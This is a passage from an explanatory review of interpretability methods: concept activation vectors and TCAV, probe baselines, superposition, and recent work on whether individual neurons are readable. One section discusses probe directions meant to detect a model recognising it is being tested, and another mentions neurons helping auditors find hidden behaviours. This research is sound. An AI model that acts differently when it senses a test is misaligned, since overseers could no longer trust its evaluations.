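where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The formula holds for points in general position, which means that no three lie on a line in the plane, no four lie on a plane in ordinary space, and so on. Points scattered at random are almost certain to meet this condition. For other arrangements the number is smaller.

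For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that a straight line cannot produce are those that group opposite corners together, as in Crabbé and van der Schaar's example of striped and plain animals. When there are at most d + 1 points, the sum includes every term and the formula gives 2^N, so a flat boundary can produce every labelling.

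Sixty pictures in 4,096 dimensions are far below this limit. A probe could separate them perfectly under any of the roughly 10^18 ways of assigning the labels "striped" and "random", so it would succeed even if an analyst shuffled the labels. With 8,194 pictures, it could separate the two groups under half of all labellings, and with 10,000, under practically none. The activations of a convolutional network can have far more than 4,096 dimensions, since a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each gives 100,352.

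The pictures also leave most of the direction undetermined. The differences between 60 activations span at most 59 dimensions. The analyst could change the probe's weights in any way in the other 4,037, adjust the constant, and get the same output for every training picture, so the direction found depends on the training procedure. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes that when there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are separable, a logistic probe tends towards the boundary with the widest margin as the penalty on large weights vanishes. That boundary is a reasonable choice for classification, but the network isn't guaranteed to use the same direction for stripes.

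### Checks against chance

The most basic check is to test the probe on pictures left out of its training set. Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set, so 60 training pictures would call for 20 test pictures. A probe trained on shuffled labels should classify about 10 of those 20 correctly, and would reach 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical accuracy of 80 to 95 percent for probes trained on correct labels.

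If a probe does well on new pictures, the two sets differ in some consistent way, but that difference may not be the concept. If the striped pictures all came from a clothing catalogue and the random ones from holiday albums, a probe that recognised catalogue photographs would also do well.

The TCAV score requires a different check, because even a meaningless CAV can have an extreme score. If the gradient of the zebra score were the same for every zebra photograph, almost every direction would have a TCAV score of 0 or 1. Real gradients vary, but they may be similar enough for a random direction to score 0.9. The average over many random directions should still be close to 0.5, because a direction and its opposite are equally likely.

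Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV again and again, typically 500 times, each time with a new batch of random pictures. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √number of runs)

A Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses also halves the significance threshold, for example from 0.05 to 0.025. The test removed a misleading result for zebras. In one layer of GoogleNet, some CAVs for "dotted" had high scores, but the CAVs for that layer failed the test.

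With 500 runs, even a very small effect can pass the test. If the average score is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.3, t is about 3, which is clearly significant although the score is barely above 0.5. The runs also replace the random pictures but keep the same concept pictures, so they cannot reveal a bias in the concept pictures.

More examples make the direction more stable. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) measured this in language models including BERT and SmolLM2-1.7B. The variance of a CAV fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples would leave about a tenth of the variance. CAVs computed as a difference of means followed this pattern most closely.

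But *α-TCAV* (2026) warns that TCAV scores do not necessarily become more stable at the same rate. For example, suppose the CAV approaches (1, 0) as the number of examples grows, but the gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph, so the network is insensitive to the concept. A CAV of (1, 0.001) then gives a score of 1 and a CAV of (1, −0.001) gives a score of 0, so the sign of the error determines the score however small the error becomes.

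### Control tasks

Testing a probe on new examples is less informative for text, because the same words recur. A probe that memorised each word's usual label would do well on new sentences, even if the language model's activations encoded only which word it was. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to measure how well a probe can do by memorising.

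Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb, applied to each word, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a control task, they assigned a random tag to each word in the vocabulary and kept it the same in every sentence. ELMo cannot represent these random tags, because they did not exist when it was trained, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

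| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it was much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Even the linear probe learned 71 percent of the random tags, so a linear probe's accuracy can also partly reflect memorisation.

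The control task can also change which layer seems to represent a concept best. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 97.2 percent accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent from its second, but selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain its slightly higher accuracy.

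*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task. In real language, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's tag, which may make the task relatively trivial. Selectivity is thus more useful for comparing probes than as an absolute measure of what a model represents.

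Selectivity also depends on the probe's size and other settings, as the table shows. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is low when the probe needs little data and few adjustments, and the paper reports that this measure does not require tuning the probe.

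Researchers now adapt the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from the step-by-step reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether inserting one of these activations elsewhere will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could predict well just by recognising an activation's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position.

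The measure here is AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random success higher than a random failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. At the layers used in the main analysis, all 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. This is good evidence that the probes detect something besides position, although another shortcut could still explain part of the difference.

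### A probe that points the wrong way

Park and colleagues' distinction between the direction for reading a concept and the direction for changing it also matters for CAVs. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and depends on two properties of a picture, the presence of stripes, c, and the amount of grass, n:

activation = c × (1, 0) + n × (1, 1) = (c + n, n)

Adding stripes to a picture moves the activation along (1, 0), so this is the concept's own direction. Four pictures might have these activations:

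| Picture | c | n | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped animal, little grass | 1 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| Striped animal, much grass | 1 | 3 | (4, 3) |
| Plain animal, little grass | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Plain animal, much grass | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) |

The dot products with (1, 0) are 2, 4, 1 and 3, which don't separate the striped animals from the plain ones because the first number includes the grass. The dot products with (1, −1) are 1, 1, 0 and 0, since subtracting the second number cancels the grass and leaves c. The best detector is therefore (1, −1), and training a probe to maximize the margin finds it. But this detector is 45 degrees from the concept's own direction.

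This error can seriously distort TCAV's results. A step of (1, −1) equals two steps of (1, 0) and one step backwards along (1, 1), so it adds stripes and removes grass. Suppose the score for some class depends only on grass, with gradient (0, 1). The true sensitivity to stripes is 0, but the derivative along the detector is negative for every picture, so the TCAV score is 0. The analyst would conclude that stripes count against the class. Repeated training would not expose the mistake, because each run would produce roughly the same detector and the result would be highly significant.

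The difference of means gives the right answer here because the two groups have the same average amount of grass. The striped pictures average (3, 2) and the plain ones (2, 2), so the difference is (1, 0). If the striped pictures had 0.5 more grass on average, the difference would be (1.5, 0.5), about 18 degrees from the correct direction. The derivative for the same class would then be positive, and stripes would seem to count in its favour. The difference of means finds the concept's direction only if the concept is uncorrelated with everything else in the examples.

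Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for brain imaging, where researchers train linear models to predict a task or a stimulus from brain signals. A model may give a large weight to a sensor that carries no relevant signal, just because it helps to cancel noise in another. Their remedy converts the weights w into a pattern. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, which applies it to magnetic recordings of the brain, gives a formula that for a single target amounts to

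pattern = Σ w / (variance of the target)

where Σ is the table of how the measurements vary together. For the four pictures, the first number has a variance of 1.25, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this table by (1, −1) gives (0.25, 0). The variance of c is 0.25, so the pattern is (1, 0).

### Patterns instead of detectors

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied this idea to CAVs. An ordinary probe predicts the label from the activation. They reverse the regression and predict each number in the activation from the label t, which gives

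v = covariance of the activation with t / variance of t

They prove that when t marks only whether the concept is present, this formula reduces to the difference of means. They call the result a pattern-based CAV. They also prove that correlated noise makes an ordinary probe's direction differ from the concept's, as the grass does in the example.

Differences in scale between neurons also distort the direction an ordinary probe finds. If one neuron's values become 1,000 times larger, the concept's step along that axis does too, but an unpenalised logistic probe produces the same output with a weight a thousandth as large. The CAV's component along that axis therefore shrinks as the concept's grows. Rescaling the activations before training reduces this problem, but researchers often don't do it.

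Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of CAV on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to pictures of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated pictures of artificial birds in which a single part, such as the beak or the wings, defined each class. This let them produce the same picture with and without the concept and use the difference in activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction on all three datasets, but ordinary probes were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it.

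The test may favour pattern-based CAVs somewhat, because it defines the true direction as a difference between activations. The TCAV results provide a second comparison. The networks had to use the part that defined each class of artificial bird, so the TCAV score should have been as far as possible from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave this maximum distance for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while ordinary probes underestimated how much these networks depended on the parts. For ResNet18, every kind of CAV gave the maximum distance.

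Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to train networks not to rely on the timestamp, then measured the share of an attribution map's total that still fell on it. For VGG16, this share was 62 percent before the correction, 54 to 60 percent after it with ordinary probes, and 26 percent with the pattern-based CAV. For the other two networks, the kind of CAV made little difference to the share, and the pattern-based correction sometimes reduced accuracy on clean pictures, as when ResNet18's accuracy on the skin lesions fell from 84 to 76 percent.

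Pahde and colleagues recommend ordinary probes for deciding whether a concept is present and pattern-based CAVs for measuring a network's sensitivity to it. The difference of means is least reliable when concepts are correlated, and the paper leaves separating such concepts to future research.

### The same concept in different layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, and the analyst has to choose which. Kim and colleagues found that probes recognised colours accurately throughout a network but recognised objects and people better in later layers. High accuracy in two layers does not mean that the two CAVs are equivalent. For that, a step along the first CAV would have to become a step along the second, whatever the input. If f is the calculation between the layers, this means

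f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation a

Nicolson and colleagues prove that this holds only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. It fails even for the common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Raising the input from −2 to −1 doesn't change the output, while raising it from 2 to 3 increases the output by 1.

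They tested the consequences on *Elements*, a dataset of simple coloured and textured shapes whose classes they define themselves. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although probes recognised shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy in both. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, results from a late layer suggested that stripes raised the scores for tigers and leopards, while results from earlier layers suggested no sensitivity to stripes.

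Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are with a score that is 1 when the influence has the same sign in all layers, and 0 when it is positive in half of them and negative in the other half. The average was 0.84 for *Elements* and 0.87 for a selection of concepts and classes in ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, at 5.5 and 2.1 percent of cases respectively, but 23 and 14 percent of cases scored 0.5 or less. Most results therefore do not depend heavily on the layer, but an analyst cannot identify the ones that do by testing only one layer.

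### Concepts that occur together

If two concepts usually occur together in a network's training data, their CAVs may be hard to tell apart. Nicolson and colleagues trained two networks to recognise striped triangles, one on a version of *Elements* in which colour and shape were independent, and the other on a version in which only triangles could be red. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers, but in the second, "red" did too.

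They consider this score misleading, because the second network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour. The CAV for "red" apparently also pointed towards "triangle". This explanation is plausible but not fully proven, because every red shape in that dataset was a triangle, so the network could have used redness as an additional clue without making errors.

Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's CAVs. Each shape in *Elements* has only one colour, and the CAV for "red" tended to point away from those for "blue" and "green". Moving an activation along the "red" CAV therefore makes it redder but also less blue and green.

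A CAV can also encode where a concept appears. When Nicolson and colleagues used only examples with stripes on the left, they obtained a CAV for "stripes on the left". Such CAVs can be useful. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often did not differ significantly from chance, so the network was evidently sensitive to position. But an analyst who did not know that all the examples had stripes on the left would have labelled the first CAV just "stripes".

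### Different examples, different directions

Another difficulty is that a probe's accuracy can depend on the choice of negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues tested probes on a network that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or not, with 70 pictures for each medical concept, such as irregular streaks. With random pictures of lesions as the negative examples, the probes were only 50 to 65 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent with pictures in which doctors had marked the concept as absent.

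But the new CAVs for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this is because the two concepts shared the same negative examples. For example, suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for regular vessels, (−1, 0) for irregular ones and (0, −3) for pictures without visible vessels. Subtracting the last average from each of the first two gives (1, 3) and (−1, 3), which point in similar directions because both mainly represent the presence of vessels.

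Nicolson and colleagues decided that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. They were mostly consistent across layers, and the irregular forms of the medical concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. A less careful analyst could easily have reported that the network used these concepts as a dermatologist would.

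A concept's CAV also depends on the source of the pictures used to compute it. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed CAVs for 32 concepts in the same network, once with pictures from the ADE20K dataset and once with pictures from the Pascal dataset. The CAVs detected the concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

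The grass example shows how two good detectors of one concept can be so different. If grass moves the activation along (1, 1), the best detector of stripes is (1, −1). In a second dataset, the main distraction might be water, which moves the activation along (1, −1). The best detector there is (1, 1), at right angles to the first, although the direction for stripes itself is (1, 0) in both datasets. The low similarity is therefore strong evidence against treating a probe's CAV as the network's direction for a concept, but it doesn't show that the network represents "rock" in two different ways.

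The choice of dataset also changed explanations that did not use CAVs. Ramaswamy and colleagues expressed the network's predictions as a weighted sum of labelled concepts. With the ADE20K dataset, the most important concepts for hockey arenas were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, but with Pascal they were plaything and road. They recommend using a dataset whose pictures resemble the network's training data.

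Better pictures may not help if the network hardly represents the concept, as with the showers and bathtubs in the bathroom example. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined ten randomly chosen scene classes in this way, and for each class, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to learn than the class itself.

### Different wording, different directions

In language models, the examples are usually prompts, and their wording can determine the direction. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Researchers compute these directions by subtracting the average activation for prompts that suggest ordinary use from the average for prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six introductions of each kind, paired every test introduction with every ordinary one to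 make 36 pairs, and kept the rest of the text identical.

Two directions computed from the same pair of introductions, each using a separate half of the texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. More texts with the same introductions would therefore have produced a very precise direction for that wording, but not one that held for the concept in general.

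The wording affected whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, 21 of the 36 pairs gave a positive correlation between size and score, and 15 gave a negative one. Two earlier studies had disagreed about this correlation, and both of their results fall within the range that Noël found. Each correlation is imprecise because it is based on only four models, but Noël also found both positive and negative correlations in two other model families.

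Noël also checked how high a meaningless direction could score. The usual measure takes the best result from any layer, which makes a high score by chance more likely. For one published set of directions, Noël kept the same 204 pairs of prompts but chose at random which prompt in each pair to subtract from the other. The resulting directions scored 70 to 116 percent of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the random directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

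A simple classifier that only counted words also told the two kinds of test text apart, with an AUROC of 0.993, because one kind consisted of multiple-choice questions and the other of real users' requests. A direction can therefore separate these texts by responding to their format alone. Noël does not conclude that models fail to recognise tests, and they may well recognise them.

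## More concepts than dimensions: superposition and the dispute over neurons

The directions in Noël's study changed with the wording of the prompts. Reading neurons one at a time avoids this problem, because each neuron is already an axis of the network's activation space and nobody has to collect examples of a concept first. Most researchers gave up this approach, however, because many neurons responded to things that seemed unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than its activation space has dimensions. In October and November 2026, several groups published evidence that neurons are much easier to read than this explanation implies.

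### Neurons with several meanings

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* to study a network as a biologist studies cells, by examining every neuron and connection even if it took thousands of hours. They worked on InceptionV1, also called GoogleNet, the classifier that Kim and colleagues used. They could understand much of it, including how circle detectors combined the outputs of curve detectors and how later neurons detected a dog's head by combining eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

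Other neurons were hard to interpret because they responded to unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The most famous one, in a late layer, responded strongly to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Its connections are also hard to interpret, since an analyst can't tell whether a later neuron receives "cat" or "car" from it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the whole project. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained AlexNet, an older image classifier, less completely and less clearly than the network's principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

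Neurons in language models looked even less interpretable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) cites two results from 2023. Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

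Superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts, with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). These directions are at right angles, so the concepts don't interfere. But the first neuron's value is 0.6 for one concept and 0.8 for the other, so it looks polysemantic. An analyst could fix this by rotating the axes to line up with the two directions. That doesn't work for superposition, because there are more concepts than axes and no rotation can give each concept its own.

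### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all exactly at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) bases its hypothesis on the second fact.

The cosine of the angle between two directions is their dot product, since both have length 1. In a random direction, each of the 4,096 numbers is typically about 1/64 in size, because their squares have to add up to 1. The dot product of two random directions therefore adds up 4,096 terms of about 1/4,096 each, half of them positive and half negative on average. Most of this cancels out. A sum of n such terms is typically about √n times as large as a single term, which gives

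typical cosine ≈ 64 × 1/4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

This corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees. Larger cosines are very rare. For two random directions in d dimensions,

probability that the cosine is beyond ±ε ≤ 2 exp(−dε²/2)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, the probability is at most one in 390 million. N directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair fails is no greater than the number of pairs times the probability for a single pair (the union bound). For 28,000 directions this product is just below 1, so some set of 28,000 directions must exist in which every pair has a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. That is almost seven times the number of dimensions, and it is a cautious estimate. The guaranteed number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions raises it to about 780 million.

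Storing many concepts is therefore easy, but reading them gets harder as more are active together. If an activation contains one concept at strength 1 and k others at the same strength, all in random directions, the others change the reading for the first by about √k/64. This error, called interference, is about 0.16 with 100 others and about 0.49, or half the size of the signal, with 1,000.

### Three concepts in a plane

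A very small case shows exactly what interference does. Take two dimensions and three concepts, A, B and C, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5. A later layer reads each concept by taking a dot product and may then replace negative results with zero.

| Active concepts | Readings for A, B and C | After replacing negatives with zero |
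|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the interference is negative and the simple rule removes it, so the layer recovers all three concepts correctly from two numbers. When A and B are active together, each appears at half its strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as when none is active.

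How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If three concepts are each active 1 percent of the time, independently of one another, then more than one is active in only about 1 percent of the cases where any is active. If each is active half of the time, the figure is 57 percent.

The alternative is to give A and B one dimension each and to drop C, always guessing its average. Suppose that each concept is either present (1) or absent (0), that all three matter equally, and that p is the probability of each being present. The average squared errors are

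sharing the plane: 1.5p² + 1.5p³

dropping C: p(1 − p)

The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. With p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.00015 and dropping C gives 0.0099, about 65 times as much. With p = 0.5, sharing gives the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.25 for dropping C. Sharing therefore gives a lower error when concepts are rare, as most are. For example, few sentences mention zebras, and few places in a photograph contain a dog's nose.

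Both neurons in this example are polysemantic. The first has a value of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The second distinguishes B from C but doesn't respond to A.

### Superposition in small trained networks

That such a scheme would pay does not mean that training finds it. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks to squeeze a long list of numbers x into a shorter list h and then rebuild it:

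h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each number in x stands for one concept. Column i of W, written W_i, is the network's direction for concept i, and b is a list of constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The researchers generated the data themselves, so they could set how often each concept was active and how much an error in it counted.

One network had to represent five concepts of different importance in two dimensions. When all the concepts were active all the time, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. The directions to neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so an active concept also produces a positive reading for its neighbours. The constants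 in b can remove these false readings by subtracting a little from every reading.

Without the ReLU rule, the network never represented more concepts than it had dimensions. In that case the error that training reduces is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_i · W_j)²

where I is the importance of a concept and the second sum covers all pairs of different concepts. The first sum shrinks when more concepts get a direction of full length, and the second grows when directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues show that the overlap always costs too much here. With the rule, negative overlap costs nothing as long as only one concept is active, as in the table above.

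Elhage and colleagues also found that as a concept became rarer or more important, the network switched abruptly between ignoring it, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. A network could also compute the absolute values of numbers that it stored in superposition. These results show that superposition can occur in a trained network, but Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks.

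If real networks do the same, a neuron responds to a nearly arbitrary mix of unrelated concepts that share it only because they rarely occur together. Many researchers concluded that they had to disentangle the activations before they could study anything, and sparse autoencoders are designed to do this.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In* and now at the startup Goodfire, argues that he and his colleagues misread their own examples. According to *推翻一切！* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese press report on his essay, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spray from a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels push its value in the opposite direction.

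Gao blames the tool researchers used to find out what a neuron responds to, a program that changed an image step by step until the neuron's value was as high as possible. The network had learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, and the program tended to fill its images with whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron needed them. Cammarata's newer version keeps the image's effect on the network closer to that of real photographs, and he also looks at what lowers a neuron's value the most.

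The other classic example was a circuit in which a car detector fed into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and took it to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Gao, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, as both dogs and cars often do. This was the only such circuit that *Zoom In* presented, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

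The new readings are plausible, and the foxes and flames support the V shape because they are neither cats nor cars. But people are good at finding something two pictures have in common when they look for it. A stricter test would be to predict the neuron's responses to new pictures before measuring them.

Cammarata also retrained the network with more recent design improvements, leaving its size and training data unchanged. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had coarser concepts rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. For example, they had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Gao describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network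 from scratch. All ten were readable, including one for curves and loops in general that replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This is the best evidence in the essay against superposition as a general rule, because a shortage of neurons should produce superposition. It also points to a gap in the toy models, whose concepts were independent and had to be reconstructed separately. A real classifier can save room by merging similar concepts if the distinction between them hardly affects the label. It is less clear how far this applies to language models, which have to keep a huge number of names and facts distinct.

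Cammarata proposes a different explanation, recursive generalization, for neurons that still seem to have several meanings. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect a related thing, and then something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. But a long enough chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything. Gao gives an example that goes from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, to dogs in fields of flowers, and to broccoli. The explanation is therefore convincing only if researchers can watch the steps occur in that order during training, as Cammarata says he has done for many neurons.

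### Ninety percent with one main job

A neuron in a recent language model can take large negative as well as large positive values, and Cammarata treats the two ends, or poles, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

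He warns against taking these numbers too literally. They depend on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron, for instance, activates strongly on text about the *Titanic* and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. The numbers also depend on how concepts are divided, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one concept or two. The tool also makes mistakes. It listed several "unrelated" functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

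This result differs sharply from the 2023 figure of 1.7 percent, but the model, the tools and the standard all changed in between, so nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the neurons. Raters who expect related offshoots will also find more relationships than raters who don't. Having independent raters judge the neurons, with some random mixtures hidden among them, would settle much of this.

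### Small circuits of neurons

Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons were better units of analysis than their reputation suggested. They looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether a verb is singular or plural in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". To test a set of neurons, they set all the others to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the correct verb. They then set only the chosen neurons to their averages and checked whether the preference disappeared. A set of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly.

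Earlier studies needed far more neurons than sparse autoencoder latents for the same task. Arora and colleagues attribute this to two choices in those studies. First, the studies measured the output of the feed-forward block, where a further set of weights has already mixed the neurons' values. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the studies ranked neurons by Integrated Gradients, which is noisy in deep networks. A better ranking method closed the remaining gap.

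Neurons are therefore a workable unit for explaining this behaviour. This doesn't show that each of the 200 has a single meaning, since a neuron that helps with plural verbs here could do something unrelated in a text without plural verbs.

### Pruning, describing and simulating

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published on 10 November 2026 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. They studied one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of its feed-forward blocks consists of many small blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word piece.

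They first removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, separately for each word piece. The model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word piece, rose by only 2.9 percent. So the model needs relatively few strong activations at a time. But this doesn't count against superposition, which requires that few concepts be active together. A network that stored three unrelated concepts in each neuron could give the same result. A small average rise may also hide large errors on a few unusual texts.

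Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This bears more directly on whether neurons are arbitrary mixtures, which ought to produce several modes of similar weight. It also changes the question somewhat, because similarity of meaning becomes secondary. Two texts that look unrelated to a reader belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same connections in both. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

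AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. One describes a neuron that responds to the percent sign in "the 1%" when the text is about inequality of wealth. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
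- **Simulation.** The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
- **Writing.** Texts written from the description activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces.

Detection is the easiest of these, since random text rarely mentions inequality or Colorado. A description that listed two unrelated topics could also score well. Simulation is more demanding because the values have to be right for each word piece, and a description that failed to capture what the neuron does would repair little. But more than a quarter of the repairable damage remained, and the test covered only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most, because most of a neuron's influence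 comes from its highest and lowest 3 percent of values.

### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons are based on what makes them respond, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what they contribute. A neuron in a feed-forward block always adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's current value, to the running total. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron helps the model write "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by these unrelated inputs, but its output has a single, simple effect. An automatic description of when it responds doesn't mention "John".

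In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. If neurons typically added mixtures of unrelated concepts, with other neurons cancelling the unwanted parts, the share should have been much higher. The finding is weaker evidence about neurons that serve different purposes in different texts. Under superposition, concepts that share a neuron should seldom occur together, so the low rate is partly what its supporters would expect too.

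Shone and Dunlap also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. Reading one neuron would therefore give only a small part of the explanation.

Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), examines whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training. None of this required labels or a second network. These results are a good reason to look at neurons before training anything, regardless of whether the superposition account is correct.

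### Neurons needed for one word piece

The pruning result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each word piece for the loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9 percent.

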